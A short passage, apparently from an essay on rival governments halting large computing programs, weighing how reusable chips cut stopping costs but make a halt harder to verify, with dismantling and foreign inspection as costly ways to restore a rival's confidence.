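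Reusable equipment would make a project cheaper to stop, but it would also make the halt harder to prove. If a government ended its program and kept the chips for weather forecasting, it could restart within weeks, and its rival would know that. In the example without termination costs, a rival that put the chance of a lasting halt at 60% would stop as well. If seeing the intact data centers lowered its estimate to 30%, it would continue. Dismantling the chips or letting foreign inspectors monitor them could raise the estimate again, but dismantling would lose the salvage value, and inspection would require the agency to give up some secrecy.
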